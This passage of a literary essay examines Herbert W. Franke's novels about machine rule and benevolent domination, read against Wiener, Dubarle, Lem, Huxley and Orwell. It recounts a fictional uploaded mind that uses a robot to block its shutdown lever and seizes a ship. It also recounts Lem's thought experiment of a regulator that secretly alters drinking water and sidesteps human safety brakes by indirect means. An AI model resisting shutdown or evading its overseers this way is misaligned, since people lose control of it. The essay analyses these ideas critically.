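# Cybernetic control and benevolent domination in Herbert W. Franke's fiction

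## Cybernetics, and control in Huxley, Orwell and Lem

Herbert W. Franke (1927–2022) was an Austrian physicist, computer artist and science fiction writer. Between 1961 and 2007 he published about twenty novels, many of which describe societies where machines watch over people, feed them and amuse them, leaving them content but with little left to decide. This kind of rule can be called benevolent domination, though Franke is not known to have used the phrase. The ideas behind the theme come largely from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s.

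Franke took his doctorate in physics at the University of Vienna in 1950, with a dissertation on electron optics. He worked for Siemens in Erlangen, and from 1957 made his living as a freelance writer on science and technology. He also taught at the University of Munich. In *Herbert W. Franke with Charlotte Kent*, an interview published weeks before his death, Kent (2022) asked him about one of his first posts there, a lectureship in "Cybernetical Aesthetics". Franke described the subject as a rational theory of art that starts from how people's senses and brains take in information. He thought of his fiction in a similar way. In *About Myself*, Franke (1978) called himself "a scientist and cybernetician" and science fiction a thought experiment.

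In Wylutzki and Kettlitz's *Das Science Fiction Jahr 2023*, Hans Esselborn, a literary scholar at Cologne, traces the two kinds of rule in Franke's novels, by force and by comfort, to Franke's own life. As an adolescent, Franke served in the labour service and the military during the last phase of the Third Reich. After the war, he saw the consumer society of the West German boom replace dictatorship. This is an insider's reading, since Esselborn co-edits Franke's works and was on friendly terms with him.

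Franke confirmed the first half of this. In an interview with Meier, in *Technology Is Not a Threat to Art*, he described the threat of perfect surveillance as something he "already had to experience as a teenager under National Socialism". He told Kent about a librarian who fetched him banned books by Kafka, Meyrink and Perutz from a secret store during the Nazi period. The link to the boom is Esselborn's inference. It fits the dates, but Franke did not mention the boom in either interview.

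### Feedback, from a room to a society

The central idea of cybernetics is feedback, in which a system measures its own output and uses the result to correct its behaviour. A thermostat works this way. Someone turns the dial to 20°C, which becomes the set point, the temperature the system is meant to hold. If the thermometer reads 18°C, the thermostat switches the heating on, and at 20°C it switches the heating off. If someone opens a window and the temperature drops to 18°C, the heating comes on again.

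Wiener saw that the scheme applied to much more than boilers. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, an extract from his book *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) compared the fast computer to a central nervous system, with thermometers and photoelectric cells as sense organs and motors to do the work. Living bodies also use feedback. Homeostasis is the steady state that a system maintains by correcting every deviation. In *Summa technologiae*, the Polish writer Stanisław Lem (1964) defined it as a tendency to seek equilibrium and outlast change, and counted armour, skeletons and a constant body temperature among the means of achieving it.

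Two limits of the thermostat matter when the same scheme is used to control more than room temperature. The device measures the temperature of the air rather than how warm a person feels, and someone with a fever may shiver at 20°C. It also doesn't choose the 20°C target, which somebody outside the loop set.

A government could regulate a population in the same way as the room. For example, a government that wants calm might tolerate ten complaints a month per thousand people. If it counts fifteen one month, it can investigate the complaints and fix their causes, hand out tranquillisers, or jail the people who complain. Any of these may bring the figure back to ten, and an official who sees only the figure cannot tell which one did. Rule by force and rule by comfort can therefore use the same control system and differ only in how they correct deviations.

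Four questions are useful for comparing Franke's societies: what do the rulers or their machines measure, what do they hold steady, how do they correct people who deviate, and who chose the goal? The list was drawn up for this report and does not come from Wiener or Franke. The last question is the easiest for readers to forget, because people have little reason to ask it when a society runs smoothly.

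### Dubarle's governing machine

Dominique Dubarle extended the ideas of *Cybernetics* from machines to states in a review in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, within weeks of the book's publication. Dubarle was a Dominican friar and philosopher trained in mathematical logic, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*. Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), his book on cybernetics for general readers.

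Dubarle imagined a machine that gathers information on things such as production and the market, combines it with the average psychology of human beings, and works out how the situation will most probably develop. A state with such a *machine à gouverner* would be the best-informed player in every game its citizens play. Without any outside violence, it could confront each citizen with a choice of "either immediate ruin, or planned co-operation".

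Dubarle also saw why the machine might fail. Human affairs resemble a game with incomplete rules, and the rules change during play, partly because the players react to each result. He could think of only two conditions that would make such a game stable. Either most players are ignorant enough for a skilled player to exploit, or they have enough good will to leave their decisions to a privileged few. The second condition comes close to benevolent domination, since people give up their decisions willingly and for the sake of stability. But Dubarle feared a world state that would secure the statistical happiness of the masses through deliberate injustice, "a world worse than hell for every clear mind". Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, calls this a dystopia at the birth of computing. That description is fair but incomplete, since Dubarle also thought that the machine might make up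 for the inadequacy of the brains then in charge of politics.

Wiener took the danger seriously. He feared that one group of people would use such machines to increase its control over everyone else, though he thought the machines were far too crude to gain control of humanity on their own. Politicians might even do without machines and govern by techniques as narrow and as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. Wiener already considered an army or a corporation that uses people as cogs to be a machine of flesh and blood.

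Wiener thought the machine could not yet dominate people because it could not allow for the enormous range of what they may do. It could dominate only a society in the last stages of increasing entropy. Entropy is a physicist's measure of disorder, and Wiener meant a society so run down that the differences between individuals had vanished. It follows that anyone who wants to govern by machine has a reason to make people more alike.

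Wiener's remarks on goals bear on the fourth question. He wrote that Americans had plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. His example was an engineer who bought an expensive player piano and was interested only in the mechanism, not the music. A decision-making machine that cannot learn will carry out its instructions literally, while one that can learn may decide differently from how its owners would have. Wiener concluded that people remain responsible for the decisions they leave to either kind of machine.

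### What Franke took from Wiener

Franke could have read Wiener in German as early as 1952. *Blöde Sklaven oder lebhafte Artefakte* (Müggenburg and Pias, 2014) cites a Frankfurt edition from that year, titled *Mensch und Menschmaschine*. In a survey of Franke's non-fiction in Wylutzki and Kettlitz's yearbook, Ralf Bülow reports that Franke's popular book of 1959, *… nichts bleibt uns als das Staunen*, has a chapter on thinking machines that deals only with Wiener's cybernetics. Bülow ranks the book among Franke's weakest. Esselborn sees Wiener's cybernetics, along with the computer, as the link between Franke's science and his art.

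When Kent asked him about cybernetic aesthetics, Franke credited Abraham Moles, Karl Steinbuch, Max Bense and Helmar Frank, who had applied cybernetics and information theory to art and perception. He did not mention Wiener, though he certainly knew Wiener's science two years before his first novel. It is unclear whether he also knew the pages on Dubarle, and their likeness to his plots does not alone prove that he did.

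The likeness is strongest on stability. Esselborn uses the term "static order" for a society designed to stay as it is, and he says that Franke treats the hardening of order as a kind of entropy, which people must counter with creativity and chance. In *Das P-Prinzip* (1995), Franke extended this idea to the universe, arguing that it behaves like a program whose aim is the emergence of dynamic, complex systems, and that variety can arise only somewhere between order and chaos. On that view, a perfectly steady society has failed, even if its members are comfortable. The book came decades after the early novels, so it is better evidence of his later thinking than of his views when he wrote them.

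Franke's non-fiction book *Der manipulierte Mensch* ("Manipulated Man") appeared in 1964. Its subtitle describes the subject as the foundations of advertising and opinion-forming, and a library record files it under the psychology of advertising. Franke had worked at Siemens, in the advertising department according to Esselborn, or in the press department according to Bülow. The book shows at least that in the years of his first novels he was also studying persuasion as a technique that anyone could use to sell a product or a policy.

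*Die unbewältigte Zukunft* ("The Unmastered Future", 1970), which Franke wrote with Emil Heinz Graul, a specialist in nuclear medicine, belongs to the wave of books on forecasting that followed the work of the American futurologist Herman Kahn. Bülow finds it full of facts, well informed about computers and less critical than its title sounds. In the same year Franke published *Zone Null*, a dark novel about a technological paradise. He apparently put most of his warnings into the fiction. Franke explained the method in a 1972 essay that Esselborn quotes. The writer builds a model and works through the consequences a measure would have if it were taken.

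The public debate of the time gave Franke plenty of measures to try out. Müggenburg and Pias describe a 1960s debate over "cybernation", the idea that self-regulating machines could take over the entire production of goods. Some feared the slow extinction of human autonomy, while others expected liberation. Leon Bagrit, a British computer manufacturer, hoped in 1964 that machines would take over everything routine and leave people free to become fully human, filling their days with art, science and good works. He wanted schools to start preparing them for this. Wiener had held both views, predicting that automation would free people from stupefying work but also bring unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s look like a harmless joke. Müggenburg and Pias doubt Bagrit's scheme because people who give up all their old routines may simply acquire new ones, a point that Franke's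 idle and well-fed populations could illustrate.

### Fear in Orwell, pleasure in Huxley

George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) is the classic account of rule by fear. A telescreen in the home of every Party member transmits as well as receives. Nobody can tell when the Thought Police are watching, so everyone behaves as if they always are. The police measure loyalty, even by the twitch of a face. They correct disloyalty by arrest and torture, which continue until Winston Smith, the minor official at the centre of the story, loves Big Brother. The Party holds its own power steady, and Winston's interrogator tells him that it wants power for its own sake.

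The World State in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) achieves stability in the opposite way. It grows its citizens in bottles, in fixed castes, and trains them to like what they will get. Nurses give low-caste babies electric shocks when the babies crawl towards books and flowers. Recorded voices teach children while they sleep. Adults have free sex, films that they can feel, and soma, a drug without a hangover. When a riot breaks out, the police spray soma vapour and play a soothing speech until the rioters weep and embrace. This can be read as a feedback loop with pleasure as the corrective. Ten World Controllers chose the goal, and one of them, Mustapha Mond, knows exactly how much art, science and religion they sacrificed for it.

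Orwell and Huxley disagree about how comfort affects people, and the plausibility of Franke's societies depends on who is right. In Orwell's novel, the superstates wage permanent war partly to use up goods, because people with leisure and security would begin to think and overthrow their rulers. Huxley assumed that comfort makes people docile. Franke's novels of automatic care follow Huxley, while his dictatorships draw more on Orwell.

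In *Literary Pioneer Herbert W. Franke*, an essay on a website devoted to Franke's work, Esselborn credits Franke with two pioneering achievements. Franke developed the static dystopias from Zamyatin to Orwell further, and he introduced the computer as a means of controlling society and simulating reality. The first achievement includes his portrayal of rule through consumption and entertainment, where total provision seems to make people happy but actually disempowers them. It also includes the chance of escape and liberation, which means the imagined order is not final.

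The point about consumption does not hold for Huxley, who had described pacification by pleasure thirty years earlier. Even Orwell describes some of this pacification. The proles, 85 per cent of his population, get films, football, beer, gambling and machine-composed popular songs, and the Party hardly watches them.

The computer is a better example of what Franke adds to Huxley and Orwell, since neither *Brave New World* nor *Nineteen Eighty-Four* contains one. Huxley's hatchery does have a complete feedback loop, but people run it. Clerks update 88 cubic metres of index cards every morning and use them to calculate how many embryos of each type the state requires, with "unforeseen wastages promptly made good". Giving this work to a machine makes it faster, but may also leave nobody who can explain how a figure was reached, as Huxley's officials can. Franke was not the first to add the computer.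 Isaac Asimov had put machines in charge of the world economy in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), and in Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952) a giant computer decides how many refrigerators America needs. Esselborn's "for the first time" therefore makes sense within German-language fiction but is too strong beyond it.

Claims about escape and change need a similar correction. Orwell offers no way out, and Huxley sends his misfits to islands where they may think as they please, which protects the order from them. But Yevgeny Zamyatin's *We*, with which Esselborn begins his line of static dystopias, ends with the city wall breached and a revolt still going on, so Franke was not the first to leave the outcome open. Esselborn says that in Franke's texts of the 1960s the situation still seems hopeless and flight is the only option; resistance has a chance only from the 1970s on. Rutwig Campoamor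 Stursberg's *Entre dos bloques ideológicos*, an independent Spanish reading, takes a gloomier view of the work as a whole. It calls Franke a subtle and often pessimistic moralist who warns against handing ourselves over to machines for convenience and who knows that technical advances have a point of no return, after which dependence is absolute.

### Lem's electrocracy

Lem was Franke's contemporary, and the two had much the same worries. Franke told Kent that he felt "especially close" to Lem's works, and that as an editor he had promoted authors from Eastern Europe. These remarks show sympathy, but not that he borrowed from *Summa Technologiae*. The dates rule out borrowing for the early novels, since Franke's first two came out in 1961, the Polish original of Lem's book in 1964 and the German translation only in 1976. Wiener's influence on Lem is easier to establish, because Lem refers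 to the chapter that Wiener added to *Cybernetics* on the unpredictable results of such regulators.

Lem makes the argument in two successive sections of the book's fourth chapter, "The Morality of Homeostats" and "The Dangers of Electrocracy", translated by Joanna Zylinska. The first section starts with a steel mill proposed by Stafford Beer, a pioneer of cybernetics in management. An electronic "brain" would respond to every disturbance in supply, demand or cost by reorganising production, while a board of owners above it made the moral decisions. Lem replied that the brain makes moral decisions anyway, as soon as efficiency requires it to lay off workers. He added that it might run the mill so well that it ruined every competitor and brought down the economy.

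The obvious remedy is a higher regulator that supervises the others and makes them respect labour law, fair competition and full employment. Lem calls it a "black box" because not even its designers can know its inner workings. It learns from its mistakes and always acts on partial knowledge.

Lem then supposes that this regulator has balanced the economy at a high standard of living. It calculates that population growth will lower that standard, whether next year or in thirty years. It also receives a report of a harmless chemical that reduces the number of days a year on which women can conceive from more than a hundred to only a few. The regulator decides to add the chemical to the drinking water. It must do so secretly, or people will drink from rivers and wells. Lem calls such government cryptocracy, or rule by concealment.

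So the designers add safeguards. The regulator has to publish every planned change, and a human advisory body can pull a safety brake. This works in the case of the drinking water, but most cases are less clear, and the advisers will often not know whether to brake. If they brake too often, they are no longer regulating anything and society slides into chaos. Lem also asks whose interests the advisers would represent.

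After a few refusals, the regulator tries less direct methods, such as late marriage or financial rewards for small families. A medicine against tooth decay might cause a genetic mutation that is harmless unless it meets another one, caused by a popular baldness remedy. Together, the two mutations reduce fertility. The regulator has no information about genes, but it finds a correlation between the dental medicine and slower population growth and reports this to the advisers. They test the medicine on animals. Because the animals have never taken the baldness remedy, the tests show no effect on fertility, and the regulator goes on to promote the medicine by every means it has.

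Nobody has lied, and the regulator has fully complied with the rule about publication. It cannot disclose a plan that it does not represent as a plan; in Lem's phrase, it is no "electronic Satan". Lem suggests that, a century later, prosperity may turn out to have come with a short tail on every sixth child, or with a general decline in intelligence, since clever people make more trouble for a regulator. He admits that the example is primitive, and a reader may well object that he has arranged the two mutations to suit his argument. But the argument needs only the general point that a duty to disclose covers what a system has modelled, while the harm may come from something outside the model.

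In the next section, "Cybernetics and Sociology", Lem turns from accidents to problems of principle. A regulator requires each part of a system to have only the information its own function needs. This works for machines and organisms, but people want to know about the whole. Societies also change their goals, so a regulator whose goals match those of its subjects at the start may later work against them. Lem would use black boxes to study society and to solve particular tasks, but would leave the decisions to people.

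Wiener feared that some person or group would use the machine against everyone else, whereas Lem described a danger with no such person or group behind it. When Kent suggested to Franke that technologies might not be value-neutral, Franke answered, as Wiener might have, "It's humans that abuse it." He is less certain in his fiction. In *Der Orchideenkäfig* (*The Orchid Cage*), one of his two 1961 novels, the machines look after people faithfully, and no one is left to blame for abusing them.

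## The novels of 1961 and 1962: illusion, drugs and automatic care

In two other early novels, human rulers are responsible for the control. In *The Mind Net* (*Das Gedankennetz*, 1961), a state tests its citizens' loyalty by feeding illusions into their brains, and in *The Glass Trap* (*Die Glasfalle*, 1962), an officer keeps his men drugged. *The Orchid Cage* goes further, because its machines look after people without any ruler directing them.

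Franke later revised some of this early work. SF Encyclopedia's *Franke, Herbert W* lists a revised *Mind Net* from 1982, and Author Wars' *Die Glasfalle* reports that the copyright page of the 1981 *Glass Trap* also marks that edition as revised. The plots below follow the first versions, which Campoamor Stursberg cites: the German *Glass Trap* of 1962, the English *Mind Net* of 1974 and the Spanish *Orchid Cage* of 1978. A few lines of dialogue come from booksellers' extracts and may have the later wording.

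### *The Mind Net*

*The Mind Net* begins with a scientific expedition of non-humans. On a dead planet they find an old laboratory containing several preserved brains. They reproduce the connections of one brain in their ship's main computer to test its intelligence, and the awakened mind takes over the ship. A reader on the novel's Goodreads page describes how a crew member tries to stop the experiment by hand, but a repair robot blocks the way to the shutdown lever. Within minutes the mind has forced the crew into lifeboats and flown off.

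Franke drops this story and tells two others. On a planet with a whitish ocean, an explorer who finds signs of intelligence disobeys his orders and is severely punished. Then a deposed dictator tries to flee his planet with a loyal assistant. Franke explains the connection only halfway through the novel. A tribunal of lawyers and psychiatrists is judging a patient named Eric Frost, who has experienced these adventures only in his mind. The mind net produces simulated realities that the person inside cannot tell from the real world. It then analyses his reactions for any departure from the behaviour the state requires of citizens.

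Frost fails the test and faces brain surgery. He escapes with Jane, a hospital assistant, into the city's sewers, where the state has no control and other misfits live by violence. But the escape is another projection, which the authorities are using to test Jane because she has shown signs of nonconformity. In later episodes, illusion and reality become impossible to separate. At the end it turns out that the brains from the dead planet belonged to Frost and Jane.

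The state in this novel measures people's reactions to invented events, tries to keep every personality within fixed limits, and operates on those who fall outside them. In a reader review on Worlds Without End, kabelfritz (2018) describes a government that lobotomises anyone whose disposition does not fit society. Esselborn, in *The Beginning of German Post-War Science Fiction*, counts the novel among those with anonymous rulers.

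The mind net lets such a state present a man with a mutiny or an unlocked door and record what he does, whereas a state using Orwell's telescreens can only wait for a disloyal act. But the results still need interpreting, and one Goodreads reader describes Frost's judges as biased and driven by ideology. The test may also provoke the disloyalty it is supposed to detect.

It leaves Frost with no sure basis for resistance. An unlocked door might be a real chance to escape, or the psychiatrists might have invented it, in which case running would be the evidence that condemns him. He can't tell which by looking, and the more convincing the escape, the better it would serve as a test. He can't rely on Jane as an ally either, since she may be part of the test or, as it turns out, its subject.

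Campoamor Stursberg finds a different dilemma in the book, in which people who know they are being deceived may still prefer a pleasant fantasy to their dull lives. This dilemma fits *The Orchid Cage* better than it fits Frost, whose illusions are mostly of punishment and flight. Readers also disagree about the ending. Campoamor Stursberg calls the awakening of the brain a catastrophe, which it is for the crew, while Răzvan Ursuleanu, a Romanian reader on Goodreads, sees it as Frost's escape at last. The opening does repeat the tribunal, with experts using a computer to examine a mind in their power, but this time the mind gets control of the computer. kabelfritz objects that nobody would build a ship so easy to capture, although by then Franke has given the reader little reason to be certain that the ship exists.

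### *The Glass Trap*

The commander in *The Glass Trap* uses cruder means. Phil Abersen is a soldier who spends his days on pointless manoeuvres in a narcotic haze. Sick of this life, he tries to wean himself off the drugs and plans to kill the commander. A parallel storyline, set at a different time, explains how the barracks came about. The last survivors of an atomic war are crossing space in search of a habitable world. Their leader is a doctor who, according to Schweitzer Online's page for *Die Glasfalle*, believes in discipline and wants to build a stable system that can survive. He drugs the men and persuades them that they are soldiers whose suffering holds back an enemy, though no enemy exists.

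The doctor's methods can sound kind. In an extract on BookBeat's *Die Glasfalle* page, someone tells a patient that he need not fear pain, because chemistry can now control almost any physical or emotional feeling. The speaker promises the patient that he will again be "a full member of human society".

Esselborn's overview adds that the dictatorship could only cover up its shortages with drugs. This method is weak because hunger and boredom normally show that something is wrong, and a drug that removes the feeling calms the men but leaves the cause in place. Campoamor Stursberg makes the related point that the commander is so attached to a fixed order that he can't see how its rigidity and lack of stimulation weaken the whole colony.

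The person who chose the goal is easier to find in this novel than in the other two. Abersen reaches him, the commander, but cannot kill him. Campoamor Stursberg explains that Abersen has come to believe life without a leader is impossible, so the commander's hold on him no longer depends on drugs alone. Abersen gives up and goes back to the drugs.

Yet documents at the end of the novel show that the colony has found new ways to develop and has broken out of the static dictatorship. Campoamor Stursberg attributes this change to the doubts that Abersen's resistance raised. A successful murder might have achieved less, since it would have left a barracks full of men who still thought they needed a commander. The documents also count against Esselborn's view that the 1960s texts offer no way out but flight. The colony changes without anyone having to flee, although Franke reports the change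 only afterwards and his hero does not benefit from it.

### *The Orchid Cage*

Unapologetic Reviews' *The Orchid Cage by Herbert W. Franke* (2025) dates the story to around the year 112,000. People on Earth have become consumers of sensations, and science has turned into entertainment. Looking for life in space is a sport in which teams compete to find traces of lost civilisations. Franke follows the studious, easily led Al, the domineering Don, and Katia, whom a genetics commission has approved as Don's partner.

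The players stay on Earth. Their equipment transmits only information, not matter or energy, and artificial bodies form on the distant planet. The players act and feel through these bodies while a computer relays the sensations back to Earth. Franke reveals this gradually. At first the reader sees explorers who behave with baffling carelessness, even kill one another, and soon reappear. Each of the novel's three parts ends with the destruction of the bodies.

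The two teams explore a city that seems deserted. Its outer ring contains highly advanced technology, while the centre looks like a half-ruined medieval town. The town turns out to be a holographic projection that hides an enormous control centre. The Bedlam Files' *The Orchid Cage* lists explosives, moving statues and hurled debris among the obstacles the explorers meet. They get some of the machines working again and find archives showing that the city's builders looked human. From then on, they want to know what became of the builders and whether any survive underground.

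At the end of *The Orchid Cage*, a local judge, the Machine, tries the visitors and holds them responsible for the damage they have done. Art meets science's *"The Orchid Cage" at Springer* describes a stage version in which the Machine sentences them to death, which matters little to the players because their bodies are only duplicates. Chris Duval, a reader on Goodreads' *Der Orchideenkäfig* page, thinks the trial likely owes something to Kafka, since Duval counts both writers as Austrian.

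The city's builders are still alive. Other readers on the same page explain that they have evolved into something like plants, tended by an artificial intelligence, and do nothing but receive pleasant sensations. They are presumably the orchids of the title. In an extract on BookBeat's *Der Orchideenkäfig* page, a visitor asks about the threads attached to them. The guide answers that the threads supply calm, contentment and happiness, as well as other things for which the visitors have no words. Asked whether they think, the guide sees no reason why they should: "Happiness comes only through feeling. Everything else disturbs."

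### How care led to the cage

Esselborn's epilogue to the 2024 English edition, quoted by art meets science, suggests how this began. The planet had fully automatic production and machines that supplied people with everything. Its society then developed its data-processing machines into machines for ethics and for fulfilling wishes. The steps that follow, from there to the threads, are an inference and not Franke's own list.

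Automatic production puts an end to hunger and work. Machines responsible for safety then have a reason to keep people indoors, because people get hurt when they travel, climb and quarrel. People living in a closed room have wishes it can't satisfy, but a machine can give them the pleasure of a granted wish without the thing wished for. They then have little use for their arms, legs and eyes. Thinking has no use either and can still cause distress, so a machine that lets it wither removes another source of harm.

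If the machines checked at any step, they would find no one hungrier, more badly hurt or less happy than before. But each step makes the next one harder to refuse, because people without legs can't walk out of a safe room, and people who can no longer think can't dislike the threads or complain about them.

The system measures how the people in its care feel, keeps their contentment steady, and corrects any lapse through the threads. The goal came from the ancestors of the people in the cage, who apparently wanted only safety and happiness. Huxley's Controller knew what his society had given up, but in Franke's novel only the machines could know, and they treat thought as a disturbance.

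Frederick Gault, another Goodreads reader, compares the inhabitants to laboratory rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains, which pressed a lever for more current and lost interest in food, grooming and sex. Unlike the rats, Franke's inhabitants receive both care and pleasure without having to do anything, so hunger and effort never interrupt them.

### Esselborn on machines without foresight

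Esselborn thinks that Franke regarded total care by machines as a dead end because automation has a fundamental flaw. In his example, the city's machines let the visitors carry on because they had no data showing that the visitors were dangerous, and their program did not provide for intervention on the surface. An automatic system learns only from what has happened, so people can change its program only afterwards. Until then it stays on the same course, even if it is wrong. Esselborn concludes that a changing world requires imagination, the ability to allow for something that has not happened yet.

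This describes simple feedback well, since a thermostat does nothing until the room has cooled. The city's defences fit the argument too. Explosives would deter creatures with one life each, but they only delay these visitors until they get new bodies. The argument is too broad, however, as a claim about all automation. Dubarle's governing machine and Lem's regulator both act on predictions, and Lem's fails anyway because its model omits something important.

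The argument also explains the damage to the city better than it explains the orchids. The machines reacted late to the intruders, but they were never late in caring for the inhabitants, whose contentment gave the machines nothing to correct. The machines had the wrong goal, and better foresight would not have helped. A machine that could have predicted every stage of the decline would also have predicted that everyone would be content, and it would have gone ahead.

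### García's vanished species

García (2022), in *Modos de la distopía y representaciones de la técnica*, compares the novel with Ernst Jünger's *The Glass Bees* (1957), about a manufacturer of automata. García concentrates on the explorers, who plan, measure and test, and who value an unknown device for the use they can make of it. This is instrumental reason, which treats everything as a means and never examines the end. García also places the novel in the atomic age. Dust that looks radioactive covers the ground, and the explorers suspect that a nuclear war emptied the planet. Don's theory is that intelligent species destroy themselves once they reach the highest stage of development, and that humanity escaped only because it stopped its atomic and bacteriological wars in time. García reads the city as the sinister double of Earth, where machines have outlived a vanished species, and finds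 a Freudian death drive in the machines' senseless activity.

The ending contradicts much of this. The species has not disappeared, and the machines' purpose has always been to look after it. Franke's later revisions cannot account for the discrepancy, because García used the 1978 Spanish translation, and Gisselle Moyano, who reports the plant-like inhabitants on Goodreads, also read the book in Spanish. García has in effect accepted the explorers' theory as the novel's own.

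García could reply that a people who no longer think have disappeared in every important way, and he does write of the disappearance of the human, but that is different from annihilation. Don believes that a civilisation is safe once it has survived its weapons. The city's civilisation survived and then lost itself through comfort, so the novel is less a story of atomic fear than García suggests. His account of the explorers is more convincing. They treat an inhabited planet as a collection of devices to switch on and take apart, and so damage the home of the people they are looking for.

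Many readers find these explorers insufferable. Jersy, on Goodreads, says they behave like small children, and Moyano asks who would let irresponsible children loose on unknown planets. Their upbringing may explain this behavior, since their world has made even exploration a game. That doesn't excuse Katia, the only woman in the book, who does little except complain and be afraid, according to Unapologetic Reviews.

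In the epilogue, Earth has not had a murder for ten thousand years. The same reviewer objects that some people kill simply because they want to. But Franke's players do kill, through artificial bodies on another planet, and these killings apparently do not count as murders on Earth. According to Campoamor Stursberg, the players at home are permanently connected to a computer that supplies their experiences. They can still move, quarrel and choose a game, unlike the inhabitants of the city, who no longer can, but they already depend on a machine for what they feel.

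## The novels of 1965 to 2007: computers that govern

The inhabitants of *The Orchid Cage* have stopped thinking, so their machines never have to refuse them anything. In *The Ivory Tower* (*Der Elfenbeinturm*, 1965), the computer Omnivac governs 60 billion people who still have plans of their own, on a planet too crowded for all of them to get what they want. Omnivac governs by calculation rather than by illusion or drugs. Esselborn groups the book with *Zone Null* and *Ypsilon Minus* as novels in which giant computers rule, and adds that in the two later ones "caring paternalism" supplements the dictatorship.

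### *The Ivory Tower*

The world government sits in a protected colony on the Moon. According to Jörg, a reader on the Goodreads page for the Hungarian edition, *Az Elefántcsonttorony*, a few clever people put questions to Omnivac, a computer the size of a large house that answers on paper tape. They might ask whether to cure a disease. A cure would cost an enormous amount and increase the population, which would restrict everyone else a little more. Omnivac's main goal is to keep the total of such restrictions as low as possible, so the disease goes uncured if the healthy would lose more in total than the sick would gain.

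Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cure would spare a million patients 1,000 units of hardship each, or a billion in total. If the extra crowding adds a tenth of a unit for each of 60 billion people, the added hardship is six billion units, and Omnivac advises against the cure, even though nobody would notice a tenth of a unit. If the illness counts as 10,000 units per patient, the cure spares ten billion units and Omnivac recommends it. Somebody has to choose how many units the illness counts for, because a faster computer can't determine that.

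Jörg likes the idea that a computer has to make the unpopular decisions, because human ideals such as freedom or education would lead to worse totals. Yet Omnivac is itself supposed to secure as much freedom as the crowding allows. It measures freedom by how few obstacles people face, so someone could count as very free without ever deciding anything that matters. The rebels who want to destroy it have a different idea of freedom, in which people have every available technology and decide for themselves what to do with it.

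Regula Tamás, another Goodreads reader, says that the computer can work out in advance what individuals and groups intend and so prevent trouble. Omnivac therefore has some of the foresight that Esselborn found lacking in the machines of *The Orchid Cage*, but not enough to stop the rebels from attacking it.

Their new recruit is Mortimer, a melancholy idealist who swears to give up his family, his old existence and his life. Romolo, also on Goodreads, writes that Mortimer hardly suspects what the oath involves. Although the group objects to a government that hinders self-realisation, it has a surgeon transfer his mind into a scientist's body and then sends him to the Moon. Campoamor Stursberg thinks the revolt fails partly because the group relies on blind obedience, which stifles its members' initiative.

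The other reason is that hardly anyone wants a revolt. The automated system meets people's basic needs and relieves them of responsibility, and they depend on it so completely that, in Campoamor Stursberg's reading, victory would only replace the computers with human dictators. This objection to destroying Omnivac is hard to answer, since somebody would still have to ration resources on a full planet. It is a weaker defence of Omnivac itself, because people could take back decisions one at a time, perhaps starting with how much a cure is worth.

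The rebels escape in a spaceship that took generations to build, along with the scientists who happen to be on board. Callibso, a German reader on Goodreads, complains that Franke explains the theory behind Earth's society in two long conversations on this voyage. The conversations are interesting, but they come after the coup has failed, so the rebels question the point of their rebellion only when it no longer matters.

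Opposition to the government turns out to be all the group has in common. Its members die one after another in their own quarrels, and the survivors try to settle an empty planet. According to BookBeat's *Der Elfenbeinturm*, the old problems from Earth break out again after a hopeful start, while Campoamor Stursberg blames a population too small to support a society. Finally, the survivors meet an alien civilisation that offers them freedom if they give up their bodies and memories. The group demanded almost as much of Mortimer at the start. Campoamor Stursberg takes the moral to be that overpopulation dissolves personal identity, but that can't be the whole moral, because the same people also fail on an empty planet.

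### *Zone Null*

*Zone Null* (1970) takes place centuries after a nuclear war between two superpowers. One of them, the "Free World", sends a team of scientists into the other's territory to find out whether it can annex the land. The scientists expect a wasteland but find an advanced civilisation that has developed in complete isolation. Daniel is the first to make contact, and the inhabitants take him in kindly.

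According to Open Library's *Zone Null*, the people in the novel have no material worries and live for play, research and art. Bagrit hoped people would live much like this once machines had taken over the routine work. They also seem to bear no grudges, since they welcome a scout for an invading army. An accompanying essay by Thomas Franke, who illustrates the edition of Herbert W. Franke's works, calls the book a novel about the art of not hating, according to Schweitzer Online's *ZONE NULL*.

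Campoamor Stursberg describes the same life as a decline. Nature has disappeared, and the few remaining people live in sealed buildings, permanently idle and distracted. Their scientists are ahead of the invaders but use their knowledge for grotesque experiments, mostly genetic, to entertain a lethargic public. They do real research, but whether it counts as fulfilment or decay depends on whether research needs a purpose beyond amusement.

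In the Free World's favor, its people still want to find things out and have an outside world to act on. Daniel grew up there, but after seeing the zone he doubts whether technology should be the final goal of human development. His superiors are not interested in his doubts. He is the only member of the expedition to return, and they lock him up because he knows too much. He escapes while they are preparing to annex the zone for its technology, and Franke never says what becomes of him.

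The four questions have clear answers for the Free World, where the leaders watch for unreliable people, keep their own power steady, imprison anyone who endangers it and choose the goals themselves. The zone is harder to describe. Kirkus Reviews (1974) called it a perfectly balanced, automated society in which "computer time is the staff of life", which suggests that people there depend on access to the machines and may run short of it. The machines keep the inhabitants supplied and amused, and someone presumably decided centuries ago that this was enough.

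Kirkus Reviews also asked which society is more repressive. If repression means stopping people from doing what they want, the Free World is clearly worse. The zone's inhabitants rarely have to be stopped, because they want what automation provides. But if freedom includes forming one's own aims, the Free World has a slight advantage, which it gives up as soon as someone like Daniel exercises that freedom.

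Franke does not judge between the two societies, and the one man who has lived in both is last seen on the run. SF Encyclopedia describes the societies' "intermingled values". The annexation could mix these values further, because a military state that acquired the zone's machines could keep order through comfort as well as force.

### *Ypsilon Minus*

In *Ypsilon Minus* (1976), a state rules a polluted city in the year 2000. Every citizen belongs to a class, from A for the ruling elite down to Y-, the "Ypsilon minus" of the title. Nobody seems to know exactly what happens to people in class Y-, but everyone associates it with annihilation. The uncertainty probably helps the state, since people could weigh a known penalty against what they might gain by disobeying. Work, reproduction and recreation follow a compulsory programme, and even enjoying oneself is a duty.

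Benedikt Erman works in the computer centre, where he checks and updates the classification files that the central computer sends him. Like Orwell's Winston Smith, he looks after records for a state that uses them against people. One day the computer sends him his own file, and he is terrified that he will end up in Y-. He goes through the data and finds that three years of his life are missing.

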